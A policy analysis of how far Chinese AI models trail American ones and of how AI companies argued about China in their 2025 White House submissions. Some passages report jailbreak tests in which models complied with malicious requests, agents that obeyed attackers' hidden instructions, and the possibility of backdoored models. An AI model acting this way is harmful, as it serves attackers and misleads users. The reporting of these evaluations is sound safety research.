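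OpenAI had also announced o3, with test results, on 20 December 2024. The lag was 13 months if counted from that date. Nearly all published estimates use the date of public release, because outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Release dates are reasonable for comparing what customers can buy, but the models inside the laboratories matter more for a race to AGI, and American companies have often had theirs for months before anyone else sees them. Chinese companies also hold models back before release, but nobody has measured for how long.

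These figures are less exact than a count of days suggests. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.5's score runs from 145.05, below o3's score, to 154.59, above GPT-5.2's. Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, so comparisons between them are more precise than the margins imply, but a difference of a month or two between estimates is still too small to be meaningful.

Estimates of the lag depend most on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 tests. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The difference may arise because developers train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or because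 they put most of their effort into the skills that everyone reports.

Tests also stop being useful once the leading models all score in the high nineties, because they can no longer show a gap between them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore uses a different set of tests for each period and gives the best model in that period 100 points. V3 scored 94.1 on that scale. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, seven months before V3, scored 95.5.

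### The government's tests

The most thorough public testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department responsible under the Action Plan for evaluating Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results comparing DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

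The results were more mixed than that. DeepSeek was close behind at answering questions but well behind at long tasks that require tools. In a table that CAISI published in December, GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent on a broad test of knowledge and V3.1 scored 89.0. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and V3.1 scored 40.0. R1 had scored 16.7 percent on the same challenges, so V3.1 more than doubled R1's score in seven months.

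CAISI measured R1's score on the software-repair test at 25.4 percent, about half what DeepSeek had reported in January. The gap does not prove that DeepSeek cheated. CAISI notes that its scores on this test are lower than those others report, probably because of its instructions to the model, the software it runs the model with and its limits on how much text the model may produce. It is safer to compare scores from the same evaluator.

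CAISI also found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. These are good reasons for a company to be careful with the model, but they don't show how far behind it is.

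Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1 percent to 91.8, but remained well behind on hacking. CAISI called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

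DeepSeek's next big model, V4 Pro, came out in April 2026 and showed most clearly how the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

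| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (public) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

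To combine such scores, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the eight-month lag was a large difference in what the models could do. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

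### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

The gap looked smaller by the summer. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In hacking it matched a model from February, four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

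On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular ranking of chatbots, and it cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months that American officials had relied on "may have collapsed".

The American lead had not collapsed in cybersecurity. A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to between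 28 and 29. The institutes called these results preliminary, and the tests measured only one kind of skill, but a chatbot ranking alone was also not enough to support a headline about the whole American lead.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's findings, shows the same split. It put the general lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

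A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone worried about attacks on American computers may care more about when a model can do this than about which country had one first.

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) gives the latest general figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. China therefore looks closest to the United States just after a release and furthest behind just before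 the next one.

By the same measure, R1 had been 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of the o1 preview. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. These three releases suggest a shrinking lag, but they are the strongest Chinese releases, and including the weaker models between them would show a less steady trend. According to the LessWrong post, the lag was smallest around the time of R1 and had grown since.

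*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other main index, two points above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which was less than two months old. The Chinese model was thus level with Fable 5.1 on one of the company's indexes and ahead of it on the other.

This evidence only partly supports the idea that the chip controls worked but came late. The lag grew for a while after R1, as that idea predicts, but then Moonshot reduced it again. Better algorithms, new supplies of chips and copying could each explain why the lag shrank.

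### Copying from American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a normal technique, and DeepSeek used it openly when it released R1. It trained smaller models, including one of Meta's Llama models, on R1's answers. The dispute is about training on a competitor's answers without permission. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this, but it published none at the time.

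The accusations had become much more official by the fall of 2026. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists actions by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, OpenAI's first public report on the subject, and new complaints from Anthropic. The House Homeland Security Committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Moonshot denies that copying explains Kimi K3 and credits the model's new architecture and training method.

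Both sides now cite the timing of releases. After Kimi K3, Chinese companies released only smaller and faster models for about two months, while Anthropic was strengthening its defenses against distillation. Some people took this as a sign that the companies had relied on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 calls the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. The release is evidence against total dependence, but only weak evidence against partial dependence, because the defenses may not stop all distillation and Moonshot may have gathered its data before Anthropic strengthened them. The two-month gap is also too short to prove much.

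The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak hacking results. This is plausible if the American models refused most requests for attacks, since a model trained on their answers would have had few examples to learn from. But the results would also be weak if the developer had focused on other abilities.

The test scores would still be accurate even if copying were proven, because a customer who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the performance they measure, wherever Moonshot's training data came from. But a short lag would then be poor evidence that a developer is about to pass the leader, since developers who rely on copying can get close and stay there but have nothing to copy once they draw level.

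### Which claims held up

In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind American ones, while Alexandr Wang put them at most one year behind. The longest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, which suggests that Toner, Xiao and Ding overestimated the American lead and Wang slightly underestimated it. This comparison is rough because the data include few early Chinese models.

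In November 2024, the commission estimated that China lagged by one to two years. That estimate was out of date five weeks later, when DeepSeek released V3, which was about seven months behind GPT-4o. The commission was right that the United States led in models, and no index from Epoch AI or CAISI has since placed a Chinese model at the frontier.

OpenAI's claim in March 2025 that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing" was right at the time, but only the "not wide" part has consistently held since. The lead has stayed somewhere between two and ten months, depending on the test, which most people would call not wide. It had narrowed before OpenAI made the claim. Scientific American, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, noted that the best Chinese models had trailed by nearly 20 percentage points on one standard test in 2023 and had since come level with their American competitors.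 OpenAI cited only R1, though better evidence existed. After March 2025 the lag grew and shrank again without a steady trend. If the trend from 2023 to R1 had continued in a straight line, China would be ahead by now.

Lutnick's phrase "far behind" was accurate for hacking in September 2025 but not for general knowledge. As a description of the whole gap, it matched the administration's message better than it matched the table from the administration's own agency.

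The worry that has held up best, raised during the fight over SB 1047, was that programmers who wanted an open-weight model might turn to a Chinese one if the bill became law. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese developers still took the lead in open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 on the index that Raschka used. It was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and so about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

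## What AI developers told the White House about China, March 2025

American AI companies sent the White House their proposals for the Action Plan less than two months after R1's release, and several cited the model. Two days before the deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Trump administration officials had made it clear that beating China was a major priority. Companies that wanted something from the administration therefore had good reason to mention China even if it didn't worry them. The evidence they offered is a better guide to their concern than how often they mentioned China.

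### Who replied

OSTP received 10,068 replies. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis of all of them by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), found that about 93 percent came from individuals. Some 95 percent of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, many of them about the effect on artists, and most wrote only a few hostile lines. IFP selected the 721 submissions from organizations that it considered most likely to contain policy ideas, and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them.

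Just Security found concern about China in nearly all the replies it reviewed, but these came from a selection of organizations, so the finding should not be extended to the public. The organizations also disagreed on what to do. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, analyzed 755 comments from organizations and found them split between calls for faster innovation to keep America ahead and calls for more federal guardrails.

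IFP also compared types of organization and found that developers of frontier models focused on infrastructure, deregulation and dealings with other countries, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. All types of commenter cited their own work.

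Of the 26 footnotes in the submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, two support a claim about China, and both are among the 14 in Google's submission. OpenAI's letter has five footnotes, four about young people, parents and education and one about the need for an act of Congress. Five of the seven in Anthropic's submission cite Anthropic or its chief executive.

### OpenAI on China's strengths

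OpenAI stated the 2030 aim twice, in slightly different words. It wrote on the first page that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and on the third that the CCP was determined to become "the global leader". OpenAI cited no source for the claim, but China's 2017 plan supports both versions.

OpenAI called Chinese AI "CCP-built" and "CCP-led". A reader who accepts these labels will assume that DeepSeek's aims are the party's, but neither the 2017 plan nor anything else OpenAI cited establishes that.

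OpenAI was more careful about R1 itself. It wrote that the model's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", which the published scores support, and that the release mattered as "a gauge of the state of this competition". A page later, this one release was its only evidence for the claim that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

The letter then lists China's strategic advantages, including an authoritarian state's ability to "quickly marshal resources", meaning data, energy, technical talent and money for chips. OpenAI inferred this ability from the nature of the Chinese state, and the record is mixed. Energy supports the claim, since China has added electricity capacity much faster than the United States. But most of China's "guidance funds" fell short of their goals, and American companies have spent far more on AI data centers than Chinese companies have.

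OpenAI went further in its infrastructure proposals, writing that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds were waiting for AI projects and would flow to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" unless the United States moved fast. It gave no source. The claim seems doubtful to me, because investors who can't get a share of an American data center have many other places to put their money, and Washington had restricted American investment in Chinese AI that January. OpenAI used the claim to ask for tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power.

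OpenAI's letter also lists the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of lending and construction abroad, among China's advantages. OpenAI predicted that China would spread systems like DeepSeek's by "coercing countries" that need AI tools and money for infrastructure, as it said China had done with Huawei. It named no country that had faced such pressure. Chinese models have since spread widely with little need for coercion, mainly because they are cheap or free and anyone can download them. Coercion is more plausible for chips and data centers, which a poor country may be able to afford only with a Chinese loan.

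The remaining two items concern state laws and copyright, which OpenAI said would give Chinese developers an edge over American ones.

On this basis, OpenAI proposed giving America's allies and other friendly countries easy access to American chips if their data centers met security requirements. These "could include" a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". OpenAI did not specify which models those were, and whether they include DeepSeek's depends on the most serious accusation in the letter.

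### Whether the Chinese state controls DeepSeek

OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. In the next sentence, it called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said that users give up their privacy and security, because DeepSeek must comply with demands for user data under Chinese law and uses that data "to train more capable systems for the CCP's use". The claim of state control is a stronger accusation, since a company the state already controls would not need to be compelled, but OpenAI gave no new evidence for it.

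OpenAI's point about Chinese law is sound, although the company cited no statute. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to cooperate when the police or security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. American agencies can demand data too, but companies can challenge those demands in independent courts. Chinese companies have no comparable protection.

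Those laws apply to every company in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies. They give the state power over DeepSeek, but they aren't evidence that officials decide what it builds, which is what most readers would take "state-controlled" to mean.

DeepSeek's ownership suggests that the state did not control it. The hedge fund High-Flyer had paid for DeepSeek's research, and Chinese company records in early 2025 showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in control. No state investor was publicly known. These facts also give little support to OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-subsidized". DeepSeek may have had tax breaks of the kind that Chinese governments give many technology firms, but OpenAI cited none, and in the same letter it asked the US government for tax credits and loans for its own industry.

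Formal ownership is a poor guide to who controls a company in China, however, and the state took a close interest in DeepSeek once it was famous. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and another with Xi Jinping in February. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told they could not travel abroad freely and that provincial officials were screening potential investors. If the report is right, DeepSeek was losing some of its independence when OpenAI wrote to the White House, though OpenAI did not mention any of this.

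A month after OpenAI's letter, on 16 April 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. It also said that DeepSeek had ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, and censored its chatbot's answers to suit the party. These findings considerably strengthen the case against the app, but they are weaker evidence of state control, because business ties to state bodies are common in China and every public chatbot there has to censor its answers.

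In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably keep doing so. The official published no proof. If the claim is true, it would matter more than who owns the company, since a private company that helps the military by choice is as much of a concern as one that does so under orders.

OpenAI also blurred the difference between DeepSeek's online service and its models. Text typed into the app goes to DeepSeek's servers, where Chinese law applies, but people can also download R1's weights and run them on their own machines, where the text stays unless the surrounding software sends it elsewhere. Because the models are "freely available," as OpenAI put it, a careful user can avoid the loss of privacy it described. Microsoft acted on this distinction in 2025. It offered R1 to customers on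 its own cloud, but its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that May that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app.

Running the model locally does not remove every danger. A developer could train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1, run without the app, wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had caused this by accident, and did not consider sabotage the most likely explanation. Even unintended flaws may be dangerous in a power station's software. OpenAI's narrower warning against building on DeepSeek in critical infrastructure is much easier to defend than its claim about who runs the company.

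### What the tests of R1 showed

The only link in OpenAI's letter that supports a claim about China goes to a test by the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The link appears to be attached to the words "privacy and security", but the test measured neither privacy nor state control. The test, which cost less than $50, used 50 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. The researchers used an automatic jailbreaking method, which rewords a request until the model stops refusing, and R1 complied with all 50 requests.

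That result bears on OpenAI's next sentence, which says that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. It supports the claim when they are compared with OpenAI's o1. SecurityWeek reported that the attack worked on o1 26 percent of the time and on the other models between 36 and 96 percent of the time.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* identifies the model at 96 percent as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama, the best-known American open-weight model, failed on two fewer of the 50 test prompts than R1. TechRadar calls the model that failed 86 percent of the time "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. Readers who commented on Cisco's chart took it to be OpenAI's own GPT-4o.

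OpenAI explained R1's behavior as "a reflection of how the CCP views violations of American IP rights". Llama's score counts against that explanation, since Meta's model did nearly as badly and the CCP had no part in making it. More likely, DeepSeek put little work into refusals. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek's later V4 Pro, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, which suggests that the company still had not put much more work into them.

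Anthropic ran its own test of R1, and its letter of 6 March (Anthropic, 2025) reported that the model had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the wording made a malicious purpose plain. Amodei had said in an interview the month before that R1 was the worst model the company had tested in this respect. The letter does not state how many questions Anthropic asked, what share R1 answered, whether the answers were correct or how American models did on the same questions. The claim about R1 has no footnote, though a sentence on the previous page about Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two.

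It still counts as measured, because Anthropic ran a test and reported the direction of the result. In CAISI's later jailbreaking tests, an updated R1 complied far more often than American models did, which makes Anthropic's result more credible.

Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". A model that answers every question about a pathogen is dangerous only if its answers give a would-be attacker knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and R1's did not. The one model in the letter that worried Anthropic in this respect was American, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company reported "concerning improvements" in that model's ability to support parts of biological weapons work.

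The worry was that a later open-weight model might combine Claude's knowledge with R1's willingness to answer dangerous questions. Such a model would be a problem wherever it came from. Refusals offer limited protection once the weights are public, because a person with modest skills can retrain a downloaded model, whether Llama or R1, to stop refusing. Anthropic therefore asked the government to build up its capacity to test powerful models, "foreign or domestic", and to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The case for testing does not depend on a race with China. An American testing office could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, but it could have given hospitals and security agencies some warning.

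### Four companies on the same export rule

Much of the rest of the developers' correspondence concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, China and a few others could not buy them at all, and the large middle group, known as Tier 2, faced caps. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, but in March its future was still undecided, and Fortune (2025) noted at the time that the companies disagreed about what should happen to it.

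Microsoft wanted the caps removed. In a blog post of 27 February, Brad Smith wrote that the rule would give China "a strategic advantage" in spreading its AI, as had happened with 5G telephone networks, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Calls on U.S. to Ease AI Export Restrictions*. He also said that Beijing was already telling other countries that they "can't rely on the US" (Semafor, 2025). Both points are reasonable, though limited. Chinese diplomats have good reason to say this, and Huawei did win much of the world's 5G business.

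The comparison with 5G is weak in one respect. Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell, but in early 2025 Chinese companies could not make enough good AI chips for China, and months earlier the commission had doubted that they would catch up at scale. A country that reached the American cap could not simply have bought comparable chips from Huawei. Smith's fear is more realistic over five or ten years, because the shortage may have ended by then and customers may remember that the United States turned them away.

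Google (2025) said on 13 March that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies and might be counterproductive. OpenAI proposed keeping the three groups of countries, but moving most countries into the top one and abolishing the caps there. Anthropic wanted a tighter rule. Buyers in the middle group could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It asked for a lower limit, more money for enforcement, and export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. It also proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips.

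All four companies said they wanted the United States to stay ahead. They disagreed about the cost claim, which here depends on how many chips would reach China through third countries under a loose rule and how many customers would turn to Chinese suppliers under a strict one. None of the companies estimated either number in these documents. Google promised a fuller analysis by May. Anthropic conceded that finding the right limit "would require comprehensive analysis" and left it to the government.

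Anthropic claimed that earlier chip controls had "effectively constrained" rival states from achieving significant advances in AI. It offered no support for this, and on the same page it discussed R1, which was a significant advance by any ordinary standard. The weaker claim that China would have advanced further without the controls would have been easier to believe. Most organizations also leaned toward tighter controls. IFP found 194 recommendations on export controls, about 4 percent of the total, and the majority were to make the controls stronger or more effective.

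### Open models, startups and patents

Meta wanted open models to remain free of export controls. The Diffusion Rule restricted the export of some closed models' weights but exempted weights that a developer had already published, such as Llama's. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta as writing that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Export controls on them, Meta argued, would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Meta also asked federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

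Its reasoning was a fairly good inference from DeepSeek's example. It resembles the best argument against SB 1047, which is that programmers without a free American model may turn to a Chinese one. The claim that this would embed "authoritarian values" in the world's technology is weaker, because users can modify an open model, and some have retrained R1 to discuss the subjects that DeepSeek trained it to avoid.

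Platformer pointed out that Meta had not mentioned ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built on an older version of Llama (Fortune, 2024, citing a Reuters investigation). Open release thus helped the United States in the contest over whose models people use, but it also gave the Chinese army some help. How much is unclear, since the version was a year old and the researchers could have chosen another model, but Meta should have weighed that help in its argument about beating China.

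Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to lead in regulating AI models, with laws aimed at harmful uses instead of model development. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a summary of the firm's submission, said R1 had shown how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" may slow American developers and let other countries catch up. That conclusion does not follow from R1. The model showed that a Chinese company had nearly caught up, but the company's American rivals had faced almost no AI laws, and the summary named no other failure of policy.

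They also wrote that Chinese companies have a competitive advantage because their government supports jobs for AI labelers, the people who mark up training data. The summary gives no source for this. The government does support labeling, and in 2024 China's National Data Administration chose seven cities as bases for the industry. The advantage is harder to establish, since DeepSeek had trained R1 with comparatively little human labeling.

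Google's only direct claims about China concerned patents. Citing a published source for each claim, Google wrote that organizations outside the United States, including in China, hold a growing share of AI patents, and that U.S. patents granted to Chinese owners rose by more than 30 percent in a year, faster than for any other country. Google wanted companies to be able to ask the Patent Office to review doubtful patents, so that foreign owners could not use them to "block and bottleneck" American AI.

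The statistic is sound but covers patents of every kind, not only AI patents. Google gave no example of a Chinese owner who had used a bad AI patent against an American developer. Google also cited a 2013 study that put the error rate for software patents at nearly 40 percent. That error rate is a strong reason to review patents, regardless of where their owners are based.

The main claims about China, with the support that each company gave and the policy that went with it, compare as follows:

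| Company | Claim about China | Support given | Grade | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The party means to overtake the United States by 2030 | None | Asserted (China's 2017 plan documents it) | A plan to keep American AI ahead, including relief from state laws |
| OpenAI | The state subsidizes and controls DeepSeek | None | Asserted | Bans on Chinese equipment and some models in friendly countries' data centers |
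| OpenAI | DeepSeek must hand over user data on demand | A mention of "Chinese law" | Asserted (Chinese statutes document it) | The same bans |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek's models explain crimes more willingly | Cisco's test | Measured | The same bans |
| OpenAI | The American lead is small and narrowing | R1 | Inferred for the size, asserted for the trend | The whole plan |
| OpenAI | China can gather resources quickly | The nature of the state | Inferred | Tax credits, loans and purchase commitments |
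| OpenAI | China will spread its AI by coercion | A comparison with Huawei | Inferred | Help for American companies selling abroad |
| Anthropic | R1 answered most questions on biological weapons | Its own test, without figures | Measured | Government testing of foreign and domestic models |
| Anthropic | Chip controls have held rivals back | None | Asserted | Tighter controls, including on the H20 |
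| Google | Chinese owners are gaining American patents quickly | Published counts | Measured | Easier review of doubtful patents |
| Meta | Limits on open models would let DeepSeek set the standard | DeepSeek's example | Inferred | No export controls on open models |
| Microsoft | Caps on chip sales would help China's AI spread | A comparison with 5G | Inferred | An end to the caps for friendly countries |
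| Andreessen Horowitz | R1 shows the price of neglecting competitiveness | R1 | Inferred | Federal leadership, and no rules on model development |

### Submissions that did without the Chinese threat

Among the big developers, Google came closest to leaving China out of its submission. It did not mention DeepSeek, and it asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, lighter export rules and broad rights to train on public data without claiming that China would otherwise win. It did write that America's lead was "not assured" and that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome", from which White House readers could infer that it meant China. Google's requests were similar enough to OpenAI's to show that a company could argue for these policies without mentioning the Chinese Communist Party.

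Some organizations outside the industry rejected the premise that helping the largest companies helps the country. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, objected in *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* that the proposed plan "equates innovation with protection of US monopolistic technology companies", and it wanted a level playing field for smaller firms. The think tank New America argued that people will not adopt AI they don't trust, and that trust depends on progress in making AI safe, effective and fair.

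Open Markets promised an industry that "leads the world", and New America wrote of keeping the country's "global competitive advantage". Both disputed the claim that regulation would weaken the United States' position. If distrust slows adoption more than regulation does, as New America's argument implies, a safety rule could help the United States compete on AI adoption. Like OpenAI's opposite view, this is an inference that needs evidence.

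Anthropic wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It projected that training a single frontier model would by then take about five gigawatts. For comparison, Google's submission cites a forecast that data centers' power demand for AI would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic warned that without the new power, American developers might move abroad to "authoritarian regimes" that were courting them with cheap energy. Its footnote for this claim cites two articles about the Middle East, not China.

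### What the companies stood to gain

Every developer asked for things that would have helped its own business. DeepSeek was giving away a product that competed with one OpenAI sold, and a ban in friendly countries would have removed it from some of OpenAI's best markets. OpenAI also suggested faster federal approval for AI suppliers that met certain criteria, which could include having a model in the top 20 of a recognized ranking. Few companies besides OpenAI and its main rivals could have met that criterion.

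Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centers and had pledged over $35 billion for such projects in 14 countries, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against 'strategic misstep' in AI race* (2025). GeekWire noted that Microsoft and other large companies have major data centers in the countries Smith wanted to free from the caps, such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates. The Diffusion Rule burdened Google's cloud business, one of the largest, and Google asked that developers not be liable when customers misuse their models. Andreessen Horowitz, which described itself in a later submission, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers, asked for rules that would suit both.

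Tighter chip controls would have hindered Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They would have cost Nvidia money, but not Anthropic, which sells no chips. Cheap power would have lowered Anthropic's costs. Anthropic's letter does not mention copyright, but the company belonged to a coalition with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that addressed copyright in a separate filing, AI Progress (2025).

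Platformer objected that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, Meta's president of global affairs was already arguing that open models would help establish the United States in the global race for AI leadership (Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). R1 was therefore not Meta's original reason, but it did support Meta's argument, because it was the first Chinese open model that large numbers of Americans wanted to use.

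Companies with a financial stake in a policy can still be right about it, and they often know more than anyone else. Microsoft builds data centers in the countries concerned and hears what their governments are being offered. Anthropic could test R1 for biological knowledge because it had already built such tests for Claude. Dismissing their claims because they had money at stake would mean ignoring some of the best-informed testimony available, and the officials who read it had few independent sources of their own.

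A company's interest is a better guide to what its submission may have left out. OpenAI cited Cisco's test without the scores of the American models that also did badly. Meta praised open release and did not mention ChatBIT. Readers could find both omissions within minutes by asking what a competitor would have added, and the competitors had written to the same office. Claims that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. Anthropic wrote that R1 was not dangerous, although saying the opposite would have strengthened its case for new controls. It also wrote that, if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers like itself to test for them. That requirement would have burdened Anthropic, although less than rivals that did not yet run such tests.

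Meta's later conduct complicates its argument but does not refute it, since a company can believe that its country needs the best open models and still prefer to sell its own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Meta planned to release open versions of its next models but keep some of the largest to itself. In August it published an open model, Muse Glimmer, and in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Mark Zuckerberg again called for Washington to remove the "hurdles" that American open models face. Meta had warned in 2025 that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the standard. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even without such controls.

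## The claim that state laws and copyright would hand China the lead

In its letter to the White House, OpenAI said that China would benefit from the AI laws that state legislatures were writing and from copyright rules that kept developers from training models on other people's work. It called both a source of "arbitrage", or profiting from the difference between two sets of rules. In each case the restriction would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Both arguments depend on how much the restriction would slow American developers.

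### OpenAI's case against state laws

OpenAI took its count of 781 state bills from a TechCrunch article published in early March 2025. It argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies, so they "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" on those companies but not on their Chinese competitors.

The argument that state laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies than American ones is mostly right. A state attorney general can sue OpenAI and collect a fine because the company has its offices and money in the United States. A judgment against DeepSeek might achieve little beyond getting its app removed from American app stores. But this difference helps a Chinese company mainly when it sells to Americans, and in China it has to obey Chinese rules.

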